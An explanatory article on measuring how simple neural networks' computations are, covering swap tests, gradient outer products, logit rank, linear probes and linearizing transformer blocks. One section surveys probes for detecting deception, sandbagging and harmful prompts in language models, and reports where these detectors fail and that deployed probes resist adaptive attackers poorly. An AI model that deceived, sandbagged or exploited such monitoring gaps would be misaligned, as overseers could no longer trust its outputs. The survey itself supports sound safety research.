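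For (x₁ + x₂)², the direction to choose is (1, 1), along which x₁ and x₂ change equally. The input (3, 1) splits into (2, 2) along this direction and (1, −1) perpendicular to it, and (5, 1) splits into (3, 3) and (2, −2). Combining the first part of (3, 1) with the second part of (5, 1) gives (2, 2) + (2, −2) = (4, 0). The function equals 16 at (4, 0), the same as at (3, 1), but 36 at (5, 1).

This swap test generalizes the scrambling experiments of Shah and colleagues, who built their own data and so knew which features to scramble. Morwani and colleagues could apply the test to ordinary photographs. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network trained on the ImageNet collection, and froze its weights. The network produced 2,048 numbers for each image. They then trained a head, a small network with one hidden layer of 100 units, to classify images from those numbers. They did all the splitting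 and mixing on the 2,048 numbers, not on pixels.

They chose the directions with the largest singular values in the head's first layer. In the table, "rest swapped" means the mixture keeps the component of the image whose label counts as correct, and "component swapped" means it keeps only the rest of that image. The last column shows how much the logits change when the rest is swapped, relative to the original logits.

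| Data | Directions kept | Accuracy | Accuracy, rest swapped | Accuracy, component swapped | Change in logits, rest swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary Imagenette (a fish or a dog) | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 29% |
| Imagenette (ten classes) | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 34% |
| Waterbirds (water birds or land birds) | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 25% |
| Digits joined to photographs | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 39% |

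On binary Imagenette, one of 2,048 directions therefore carries nearly all the information the head uses to choose a class. Swapping the component along that direction leaves the head no more accurate than chance.

The logits are less well preserved than the accuracy. A 29% change in the logits rarely moves an image across the class boundary, but it could matter to someone who uses the probabilities. The accuracies for binary Imagenette are also consistent with anywhere from 3% to 17% of predictions having changed, depending on how much the errors overlap.

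A linear classifier would also use about ten directions for ten classes, and the head was close to linear. When Morwani and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the head's decision boundary along the two strongest directions, it was about 96% accurate on binary Imagenette and 97% on Waterbirds. But these results describe only the head. The one direction that separates fish from dogs combines numbers that a 50-layer network computed, so it may be an extremely complicated function of the pixels.

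The most important caution is that measuring only the rank of the weights can miss a low-dimensional dependence. The networks in the table were trained in the *rich* regime, where training can change the starting weights substantially, and the effective rank of their first layer dropped sharply towards the end of training. In the *lazy* regime, a second way of training the head, the starting weights are scaled so that small changes are enough to fit the data, and the weights stay close to their random starting values. The effective rank of the first layer then remained high throughout. Morwani and colleagues nevertheless found a single direction for binary Imagenette that kept accuracy at 90.1% after the swap, compared with 92.8% before it. They searched for directions along which the fixed network still classified correctly, while its output from the rest was uninformative. The search did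 less well on the ten-class data, where accuracy fell from 80.0% to 68.3% even with 15 directions.

The unused directions often contained useful information. Morwani and colleagues removed the directions that the first head relied on in binary Imagenette, and a second head trained on what was left still reached 91.4% accuracy. The two heads shared 79% of their mistakes (counting those of whichever head made fewer), compared with about 96% for two heads trained in the normal way. Averaging the two heads also resisted random noise better than averaging two normal ones. Averaging had not helped in the experiments by Shah and colleagues, presumably because all of their networks relied on the same easy feature.

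Some theory supports these findings. Morwani and colleagues consider data where one input separates the classes linearly and others separate them only by a curved boundary, with all inputs independent within each class. They prove that an infinitely wide one-layer network in the rich regime, if training converges, ends up depending on the linear input alone. The network reduces to two opposed units whose combined output is proportional to

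ReLU(γx₁ + 1) − ReLU(−γx₁ + 1)

where x₁ is the linear input and γ is the smallest distance of any example from the boundary. The function is one-dimensional but not quite linear, since its slope halves beyond 1/γ on either side. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, prove a weaker result for general data. If the starting weights are small, then early in training the units line up along a few directions, whose number doesn't grow with the width of the layer.

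The swap test can give misleading results when the component and the rest are strongly correlated, because most of the mixtures it creates are then unlike any real input. The interaction tests that combine values from different data points have the same problem.

### The average gradient outer product

The swap test needs candidate directions, which we can find from the network's gradients. The gradient at an input lists the output's slope with respect to each input variable, and a small enough step at right angles to it barely changes the output. The gradient's outer product with itself is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the product of slopes i and j. The average of these tables over the reference distribution is the *average gradient outer product*. If the function depends on only k directions, every gradient is a combination of those directions, so the average has rank at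 most k.

For (x₁ + x₂)², the gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) times (1, 1). If the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, every entry of the average matrix is 8, so it has rank 1. Its one pattern points along (1, 1), which is the direction to use in the swap test. For x₁² + x₂², the average matrix has 4 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, so it has rank 2.

The calculation also explains how weight rank and low-dimensional dependence can come apart. Write the network as a first weight matrix W followed by everything else. By the chain rule, the average gradient outer product for the inputs is

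Wᵀ M W

where M is the same kind of average, taken with respect to the totals that the first layer computes. The rank of this product can't exceed the rank of W, so a low-rank first layer guarantees low-dimensional dependence. But the product can have a low rank when W does not, because M may have a low rank or may almost cancel most of W's patterns. That is how the lazy heads could combine a high weight rank with dependence on one direction.

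Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, propose that training makes WᵀW in each layer proportional to the average gradient outer product for that layer's inputs. If so, the directions that a layer amplifies are those that affect the output most. In networks that classified photographs of faces, the two matrices had a correlation of at least 0.97 in the first layer on four tasks. Across 121 tasks with tabular data, the median correlation was above 0.85. The match was closer when the starting weights were small, which is consistent with what Morwani and colleagues found in the two regimes. The proposal is thus a good approximation for networks whose weights change a lot in training, but not a rule that holds for all networks.

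The average gradient outer product needs only slopes, so one can also compute it without access to the weights, by making small changes to the inputs. Radhakrishnan and colleagues used it to examine a network that recognised lipstick in photographs with 90.8% accuracy. The largest diagonal entries, which are the average squared slopes for single pixels, were around the eyes. Replacing everybody's lips with those of one person lowered accuracy by only 3.7 percentage points, while replacing the eyes lowered it by 27.2 points, to not far above chance. A large drop was likely for the eyes because the researchers had used the network's own slopes to choose which pixels to replace. The small drop for the lips is more surprising and shows that the network had mostly learned something other than lipstick, perhaps eye make-up.

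Slopes can overstate an input's importance, though. For x + 0.1 sin(50y), with both inputs standard Gaussians, the average squared slope is 1 for x and 12.5 for y. Yet y accounts for only 0.5% of the output's variance, and a swap test that kept x and swapped y would never change the output by more than 0.2. Slopes can also understate an input's importance, because slopes measured at the data points miss a steep step between two clusters, as they did for the nonlinearity coefficient. They also depend on units, because measuring a length in kilometres instead of metres multiplies its slope by 1,000. It is therefore safest to standardise the inputs, use the average gradient outer product to suggest directions, and confirm them with a swap test.

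Kernel regression predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples. *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, the slopes of a model fitted this way reveal all the directions relevant to the task, even when the model has captured mainly the low-degree part of the target. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) lists current uses of a training method built on these slopes, including prediction from tables and the monitoring and steering of AI models.

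### The outputs of a language model

A language model reads a text and produces a logit for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), of which there may be about 100,000. A table of these logits, with a row for each text and a column for each token, has a low rank because of the model's architecture, even before any training. The last layer computes every logit as a weighted sum of the same activations, usually a few thousand, and the rank can't exceed the number of activations.

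*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) studies a larger table, the *extended logit matrix*. Each row is a history, the beginning of a text. Each column pairs a future, which is a possible continuation, with one token that might come next. The entry is that token's logit after the model has read the history followed by the future, minus the average logit of all tokens. For example, if the history is "The capital of France is" and the future is "Paris, a city on the", one entry is for "Seine". The last layer doesn't force this table to have a low rank, because different futures can interact with the history in different ways.

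Golowich and colleagues took about 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures from Wikipedia, and kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future. The singular values fell roughly as a power law, with the i-th largest proportional to i^(−α). A matrix like this counts as approximately low-rank if α is above 1/2, because the squared singular values are proportional to i^(−2α), and their sum over all i is finite only if 2α is greater than 1. In that case, a fixed number of patterns can approximate the matrix to any chosen relative accuracy, however many histories and futures one adds. If α is below 1/2, the number of patterns needed for good accuracy grows in proportion to the size of the matrix.

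The low rank is a property of what the models learned. The exponent was 0.536 for the trained OLMo-7b, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters, and 0.374 for the smaller OLMo-1b before any training. These two models differ in size as well as training, but Golowich and colleagues also followed OLMo-1b through training. Its table became much easier to approximate with a low rank early on, then slightly harder again. Most of the exponents for other trained models and kinds of text were also slightly above 1/2.

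If the singular values followed these power laws exactly, about 30 patterns would account for half of the total of the squared singular values in the trained model for a table with 10,000 rows, compared with about 900 in the untrained one. This calculation, like the fit, leaves out the largest singular value. But as the table grew without limit, the trained model would need about 9,000 patterns to account for half of the total, and more than ten trillion to account for 90%. An exponent above 1/2 guarantees that the number of patterns eventually stops growing, but that number can still be very large. Because 0.536 is so close to that threshold, the guarantee also depends on the power law continuing far beyond any table that one can compute. The exponent stayed about the same in tables with up to 16 times fewer entries, which is some evidence that the power law would continue.

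Golowich and colleagues prove what an exactly low rank would mean. A language model's extended logit matrices all have a rank of at most d, wherever one divides the text into history and future, if and only if a certain simple recurrent model with d internal numbers can reproduce it. That model keeps a list x of d numbers, its state. It computes the logits of the next token as Bx, where B is a fixed matrix, and after choosing a token z it replaces x with A_z x, where each token has its own matrix A_z. The matrices may be different at each position in the text. Once the tokens are known, every step is linear. (This is a statement about the model's outputs, and a transformer with the same outputs need not have linear layers.)

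Such a model isn't simple in the everyday sense, because it is too large for anyone to read and check. If the state has 500 numbers and the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the matrices A_z alone contain 25 billion numbers for a single position, more than three times the number of parameters in OLMo-7b.

*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, December 2025) gives an algorithm that learns a close copy of any model with approximately low logit rank by requesting the model's logits for chosen texts. The number of requests and the running time grow only polynomially with the rank, the number of tokens and the length of the text. The theorem doesn't yet cover real language models, because it requires the approximation error to fall as a high power of the rank d. In OLMo2-1b, the measured error fell only as d^(−0.1), so halving it would take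 about 1,000 times the rank. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories, produced a copy of rank 4,000. The copy wrote readable but odd sentences, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

A function with a very low logit rank can still be complex by other measures. Golowich and colleagues show that a rank of 2 is enough for noisy parity, a version of Paren's parity problem in which the last bit of a string usually gives the parity of a hidden set of earlier bits. One number in the state can start at 1 and change sign whenever a bit in the hidden set is 1. Its final sign gives the parity, which sets the logits of the last bit. Computer scientists widely believe that no efficient algorithm can learn noisy parity from examples alone. The best additive model of the last bit's logit explains none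 of its variance, because all of the variance comes from a single interaction among all the bits in the hidden set.

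## What can linear probes say about a network's simplicity?

A *linear probe* is a linear model trained to predict some property from a network's internal activations. If the probe succeeds, the property is easy to read from those activations, but it may still be complicated to compute from the input. In the noisy-parity model, for example, a probe with a single nonzero weight could read the parity perfectly from the state, although computing the parity takes all the hidden bits.

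### Reading a frozen layer

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, set out the procedure:

1. Run the trained network on labelled inputs and record the activations of one layer.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the labels from those activations, without changing the network's own weights.
3. Measure the classifier's accuracy on fresh inputs.
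4. Repeat for every layer.

When they tried this on ResNet-50, the probe's error fell from 99% at the input to 31% after the last of 16 blocks, and almost every block lowered it. To save memory, they first averaged each channel over the whole image, so the probe at the input apparently had only three numbers (the average red, green and blue), while the last probe had 2,048. Some of the fall may come from those extra numbers, but not all of it, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% across the six blocks that each have 1,024 channels.

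A later layer can't contain more information about the class than an earlier one, because the network computes it from the earlier one. If a probe's accuracy rises from layer to layer, the network is therefore rearranging the information into a form that a linear model can use. Alain and Bengio compare a photograph of a lion with the same file printed as hexadecimal code, which contains the same information but which nobody could read quickly. At the last hidden layer, a good score is practically guaranteed, since the network's own output is a linear function of that layer.

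### Three patterns across layers

Suppose we train three networks, each with five hidden layers, on three different two-class tasks, and then probe every layer. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Where the probe reads | Loan repayment | Shape recognition | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw input | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Layer 1 | 91% | 79% | 50% |
| Layer 2 | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| Layer 3 | 91% | 91% | 50% |
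| Layer 4 | 91% | 91% | 50% |
| Layer 5 | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Network's own output | 91% | 91% | 91% |

For loan repayment, a linear model on the raw input is as accurate as the network. This suggests that a linear model is enough for the task, at least on this reference distribution. It doesn't show that the network learned a linear function, because two equally accurate models can disagree on many inputs. To find out what the network computes, one has to fit a linear surrogate to its outputs.

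For shape recognition, the probe on layer 2 already matches the final output, so layers 3 to 5 add little accuracy on this task. They may still change the network's probabilities, and only removing or replacing them would show whether the network can do without them. Even if two layers are enough, the function they compute may not be simple.

For parity, the probes do no better than guessing until layer 5. One would expect this if the earlier layers compute the parity of only some of the hidden bits, since that doesn't help predict the parity of all of them.

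The layer 5 probe has the same accuracy in all three columns. A researcher who probed only that layer could not tell a network that has solved parity from one whose task a linear model could do on the raw input. A successful probe deep in a network is therefore no evidence of how complicated the computation between the input and that layer was.

### Probes that learn the task themselves

Even the narrower conclusion, that a layer represents a property in a simple form, needs checking, because a flexible probe with enough training data can learn to compute the property from almost any detailed representation of the input.

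*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures how much a probe can learn by itself. Its main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word in a sentence with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. In the matching *control task*, every word in the vocabulary has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word occurs. The network can't have learned these tags, so a probe can only memorise them word by word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

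A linear probe on ELMo, an early language model, scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. With ten hidden units, the probe still scored 97.2% on the real tags but only 80.6% on the random ones, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the real tags required.

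Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but it was more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Accuracy may be slightly higher on the first layer because individual words are easier to identify there. Small differences in probe accuracy between layers are therefore weak evidence about where a network computes something.

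A control task has to preserve the shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which internal states from a model's written reasoning will help when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

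*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on a control task. A probe must identify each word to assign its random tag, and some representations make this easier than others. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on the representation.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) count bits, much as Marty and colleagues did to predict which features a network would use. This avoids having to choose the probe's size separately. In one version, they imagine sending the labels in growing batches to somebody who already has the activations. Before each batch, the sender and receiver train the same probe on the labels sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next batch, the fewer bits are needed to send it. If the relation between activations and labels is simple, the probe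 learns it from the first few batches, and the rest take few bits to send.

On ELMo's word embeddings, which lie below its first contextual layer, a probe with two hidden layers was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%). But the random tags took 302,000 bits to send, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. On the first contextual layer, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000. With about 950,000 words to tag, that is roughly 0.5 bits per random tag and 0.1 per real one, compared with 5.5 bits for a code that uses no learning. Description length, the number of bits needed to send the tags, is a better measure than accuracy of how simply a layer represents a property, though neither includes the computation that produced the layer.

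### Untrained networks

A layer with random weights computes many nonlinear combinations of its inputs, and a linear probe can use them. In a small, untrained network for reading handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. Hewitt and Liang ran ELMo's word embeddings through an untrained network, and a linear probe on the output scored 96.3% on part-of-speech tagging, less than a percentage point below a probe on ELMo's trained first layer.

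To check whether a probe's result reflects training, researchers can train the same probe on a copy of the network with random weights and report the difference. Description length usually makes this difference clearer. Voita and Titov compared trained and random versions of ELMo on seven language tasks, using two layers and two ways of counting bits. The trained version needed fewer bits in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception was one layer on coreference, the task of deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing.

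### Information that the network doesn't use

A network may carry information that plays no part in its output. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested for this by removing a property from a layer of the language model BERT and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. To remove the property, they trained a linear probe to predict it, deleted the directions the probe used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

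A probe was 85% accurate at telling whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer. But removing this information from BERT left its word prediction accuracy at 94%, which was that high because BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the word was hidden, removing the information lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%. Removing detailed part-of-speech information when the word was visible lowered accuracy from 94% to 12%. Across six properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property lowered BERT's accuracy.

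The original part-of-speech experiment was poor evidence that BERT uses part-of-speech information at that layer, because the procedure deleted 585 of the layer's 768 directions, and deleting 585 random directions reduced accuracy to 56%. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) reran the experiment and found that random deletion did even more damage than targeted deletion. It then used a more precise method, which deletes one direction per tag, based on the difference between that tag's average activations and those of the rest. Deleting these 45 directions reduced accuracy to 65%, while deleting 45 random ones left it at 94%, so BERT does use part-of-speech information at that layer. The paper didn't retest phrase boundaries.

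Deleting only the one direction that a probe found, as many researchers do, can leave the same information elsewhere in the layer. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows this with a two-number example. Suppose a layer stores a property y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, y), from which a new probe can read y just as well. The network's performance collapses if it also reads the first copy and doesn't change if it reads the second, but the layer still contains y in both cases.

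Jiang found this in small models that track parity or the depth of nested brackets. A new probe for parity scored 0.988 after the deletion, compared with 0.987 before. On brackets, deleting one direction reduced a model's accuracy by nearly a third, even though a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. When Jiang deleted directions until no linear probe worked, two larger pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy, while deleting as many random directions reduced it by less than 3%. Deletion did the most damage several blocks before the layer where the property was easiest to read. All these methods remove only what a linear probe can find, so information encoded nonlinearly may remain.

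Such redundancy seems to be common. Morwani and colleagues could still separate fish from dogs after removing the direction that their first classifier relied on. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly removed directions that distinguish deceptive from honest arguments in language models, and found between 20 and nearly 100 of them. Many of these directions may be correlated copies rather than separate concepts of deception.

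### Probes for lies and harmful requests

AI developers are interested in linear probes because they require little extra computation. A language model already computes its activations, and a probe adds little more than one multiplication per activation. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B using simple examples of honesty and deception, then tested them on more realistic cases, such as concealing insider trading. The AUC (called AUROC in this literature) was between 0.96 and 0.999. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary conversations, they reported catching 95–99% of deceptive responses. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, later found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold and, after correcting it, reported a detection rate of 73.2%.

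A probe with a very high AUC can still have a low detection rate when false alarms must be rare. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents had an AUC of 0.979 but caught only 57% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and 19% at 1%. The probe read the activations of a second model replaying the agents' transcripts, so its success is not evidence of how the agents themselves represent deception.

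Lie detectors often perform much worse on new kinds of lie. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, for example to treat the user as female while denying any knowledge of the user's gender. They used the models' written reasoning to check that each one held the belief it denied. On models that had only been told to lie, the detectors typically had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracies on lies and on honest answers) of 0.81 to 0.85. On the 13 trained models, an existing probe and an existing classifier of answer probabilities fell to about 0.5, which is chance, and a new kind of probe reached 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected for beliefs that were visible there.

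A probe can fail even when the activations contain the information. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test), where its AUC was 0.606. A linear probe trained on sandbagging itself reached 0.869. Restricting the first probe to about 14 well-chosen directions raised its AUC to 0.832, but choosing them required labelled examples of sandbagging. Many directions separate the training examples, and ordinary training seems to find one that depends on superficial features of the role-play. Networks that relied on digits and ignored photographs failed in the same way.

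In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) describe a more extreme failure, in cases where a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it can answer. One benchmark probe had an AUC of 0.12 on these cases, so it usually ranked honest answers above lies, and reversing its sign would have given 0.88. Checking whether the reply denies knowledge gave 0.916 without activations. This text-only baseline serves the same purpose as the raw-input row of the table. To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues compared only replies that read "I do not know the answer." A direction based on the contrast between answerable and unanswerable questions separated lies from honest denials on two of four models, and narrowly on a third.

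Linearity does not explain why these detectors fail. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, trained language models to report whether they had lied. The AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other types. Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, found that a detector based on text embeddings had learned to recognise which model wrote an answer. It caught 89% of sandbagging when honest and deceptive answers came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same one.

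*False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that probes for malicious prompts also fail to generalise. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes for cyberattack requests did badly on long prompts when trained on short ones. A standard linear probe averages its score over all tokens. If 50 tokens score 10 each and the rest score 0, the average is 5 for a prompt of 100 tokens but only 0.05 for one of 10,000. Taking the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution. Their best probes, which first put the activations through a small nonlinear network, performed about as well as asking Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge each prompt, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google has deployed probes based on this work, but the probes still offer little protection against attackers who adapt to them.

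### Linear and nonlinear probes

If a nonlinear probe does better than a linear one, the layer may encode the property nonlinearly, or the probe may be learning more of the task itself. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) therefore compares selectivity, which is a probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on random ones. For the dictionary forms and inflections of words in English, Chinese, German, French and Russian, nonlinear probes were rarely more selective than linear ones. Turkish was an exception in several families of models. Hewitt and Liang had found a larger gap for sentence structure. When predicting which word each word depends on, probes with hidden layers scored 92% to 94%, and the simplest probe, which multiplies pairs of activations, scored 89%.

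In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026), nonlinear probes were more accurate than linear ones but led to the same conclusions. In one model, the accuracy of both kinds rose over the first 20 layers and fell over the last eight. Alain and Bengio saw a steady rise when probing for the labels that the network had learned to predict, but other properties can become harder to read in the later layers. *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation* (2026) used probes to find directions that change a model's style of answer. Linear and nonlinear probes worked about equally well, except that the nonlinear probe was about 50% better at making the model answer in Chinese.

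Linear probes can recover a great deal of information from deep nonlinear networks. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes this to constraints in the architecture. If that is right, we should expect linear probes to work even on a network whose input-output function is highly nonlinear.

### Features that are not single directions

Some properties don't lie along a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle, and the months likewise. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to compute, for example, which day comes a certain number of days after another. Nanda's small transformer also used angles to add numbers.

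Whether a linear probe can predict the weekday accurately depends on how one codes the label. Suppose day k, from 0 to 6, lies at the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). A linear classifier with one score per day can identify every day correctly, because each point scores highest in its own direction. But a linear regression that predicts the number k has an R-squared of only 0.66, because day 6 is next to day 0 on the circle.

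*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes that the days form a continuous ring. In ordinary text, some weekday activations fall between two days. This could mean that the model represents times in between, or that the preceding words shift the activations for all seven days together. To separate these explanations, the paper takes thousands of passages that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days, keeping the rest of the text the same. A linear classifier could name the day about equally well in either case, so its accuracy can't distinguish between them.

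## How much of a network's internal nonlinearity does it need?

A *replacement test* checks whether a trained network needs one of its nonlinear parts. The test replaces that part with the linear map that best fits its inputs and outputs, then measures how much worse the network performs. A probe can show what information a layer contains, but not whether the network needs its nonlinear steps.

Training the network further after removing some of its nonlinearity can let the remaining parts learn to compensate. The test then measures how much nonlinearity such a network needs for the task, which may be less than the original network used.

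### Linearizing an image network

Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff (2023), in *Nonlinear Advantage*, ran the version with more training. They let the ReLU's slope for negative numbers, normally 0, vary for each channel (the output of one filter across the whole image) and penalised its distance from 1, the slope at which the channel is linear. Training with this penalty reduced the accuracy of a 56-layer network from 92.7% to 89.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 69.9% to 68.3% on CIFAR-100.

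They also measured the remaining depth by averaging the number of nonlinear units along paths from input to output. The network had *residual connections*, which carry a block's input around the block and add it to the output. A random path has an even chance of skipping each block, so the average in an intact network is roughly half the number of layers. A linearized version with an average of only 2.7 still scored 90.6% on CIFAR-10. On the harder CIFAR-100, a version with an average of 3.1 scored 67.6%.

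Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Disselhoff linearized 80% of the channels at different points in training and found that networks linearized later ended up more accurate. Most of the difference arose in the first 15 passes through the data. A transformer that translated German into English showed a similar pattern.

They also trained networks from scratch with the same channels linear from the start. On CIFAR-10, these did about as well as networks linearized after training. On CIFAR-100, a network without residual connections scored 54.8% when linearized after training but only 45.3% when the channels were linear from the start. The network linearized after training had more training in total, but that is unlikely to explain the gap. Nonlinear units seem to help training find a good solution, even if the finished network can do without many of them. This is compatible with networks computing nearly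 linear functions early in training, because nonlinear units can affect what a network learns next before they make its output very nonlinear.

For a given penalty and task, about the same number of nonlinear channels per layer remained whether the original network was narrow or wide. This number depends on the penalty's strength, so it isn't an absolute measure of how much nonlinearity a task requires.

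### Why transformer layers look linear

Language models also rely on residual connections. In a transformer, each token has a list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, that is carried through the whole model. Each layer reads the stream and adds two outputs to it. One comes from an attention block, which brings in information from other tokens. The other comes from an *MLP block*, a small network with one hidden layer that processes each token separately.

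*Your Transformer is Secretly Linear* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a linear map could predict the residual stream after one layer from the stream before it. The R-squared of the best such map, computed over all the numbers in the stream together, was close to 0.99 in GPT, LLaMA, OPT and BLOOM models.

The residual connection can produce this score by itself. Suppose the stream has a variance of 1 and a layer's output is a tenth of its size, with a variance of 0.01. Suppose also that this output has no linear relation to the stream, so that for a linear model it might as well be random noise. The best linear prediction of the new stream is then a copy of the old one. The copy misses 0.01 of a total variance of 1.01, so the score is

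1 − 0.01/1.01 ≈ 0.99

A completely nonlinear layer would therefore score 0.99 if it changed the stream only slightly. If its output were half the size of the stream, the score would be 0.80. An easy check is to score the unchanged stream as a prediction of the stream after the layer. If that also gets 0.99, the original score is no evidence that the layer itself is linear.

Razzhigaev and colleagues found that each layer added little to the residual stream compared with what was already there. When they subtracted the stream before each layer from the stream after it and scored only the change, linearity fell considerably. They also trained small models with a penalty that pulled the streams of neighbouring layers closer together. The penalty made successive streams more alike but the change between them less linear, and it raised a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of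 language tasks from 43.3 to 46.1.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task, had the opposite effect. It made the change from layer to layer more linear in all 28 combinations of seven models and four tasks, raising the score by 0.004 to 0.38.

*Decoding Transformer Dynamics via Koopman Subspaces* (2026) cites the 0.99 figure as one reason to treat each step between layers as approximately linear. That approximation may be fine for predicting the residual stream, but the figure doesn't justify treating what a layer adds to the stream as linear.

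### Replacing one MLP block

A better test is to replace a block and see how the model's predictions change. The usual measure is *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. The loss for a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave the correct token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

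In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) replaced single MLP blocks in six models with linear maps fitted to 10,000 tokens by ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The table shows how much perplexity rose, without further training, for the blocks where the increase was smallest and largest. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Model | Parameters | Cheapest block | Most expensive block |
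|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | +1.6% (layer 8) | +12.3% (layer 23) |
| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | +0.4% (layer 5) | +3.7% (layer 31) |
| Pythia-160M | 162 million | +8.6% (layer 5) | +118% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-410M | 405 million | +3.1% (layer 12) | +29% (layer 6) |
| Pythia-1B | 1 billion | +7.4% (layer 6) | +32% (layer 2) |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2.8 billion | +1.9% (layer 10) | +513% (layer 0) |

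Replacing the first MLP block of Pythia-2.8B raises its perplexity from about 18 to about 108, while replacing any single block of GPT-2 Large raises that model's perplexity only slightly. The figures for the three smaller Pythia models come from only five or six layers each, so replacing other layers may have a smaller or larger effect. The row for GPT-2 Medium leaves out its first layer, which Balogh describes as catastrophic to replace.

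A low cost doesn't prove that a block is nearly linear, because the model may hardly use that block. To separate these possibilities, one also has to measure how well the linear map fits the block's output. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, did both, and the two measures often disagreed:

| Block | R-squared of linear map | Model's perplexity | Rise after replacement |
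|---|---|---|---|
| llama-160m, first block | 0.96 | 41 | +76 |
| GPT-2 (124 million), first block | 0.79 | 64 | +2.6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B, two blocks tested | 0.04–0.07 | 20 | +2.9 to +5.1 |

In TinyLlama, the linear maps capture almost nothing of what the blocks compute, yet replacing either block with its linear map raises perplexity by only 15% to 26%. Someone looking only at perplexity could easily mistake these blocks for moderately linear ones. But in llama-160m, later layers evidently depend heavily on the 4% of the variance that the linear map misses.

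R-squared can also be high because of a single output. In the third block of GPT-2, the overall R-squared was 0.996, but the median for individual outputs was 0.16. A few numbers in the stream have far more variance than the rest, and the linear map fits those well. The same imbalance makes linear maps hard to train by gradient descent, and an unfinished fit can make a nearly linear block look strongly nonlinear. After 3,000 steps, one map had reached an R-squared of only 0.25 on a block where the exact least-squares solution scored 0.95.

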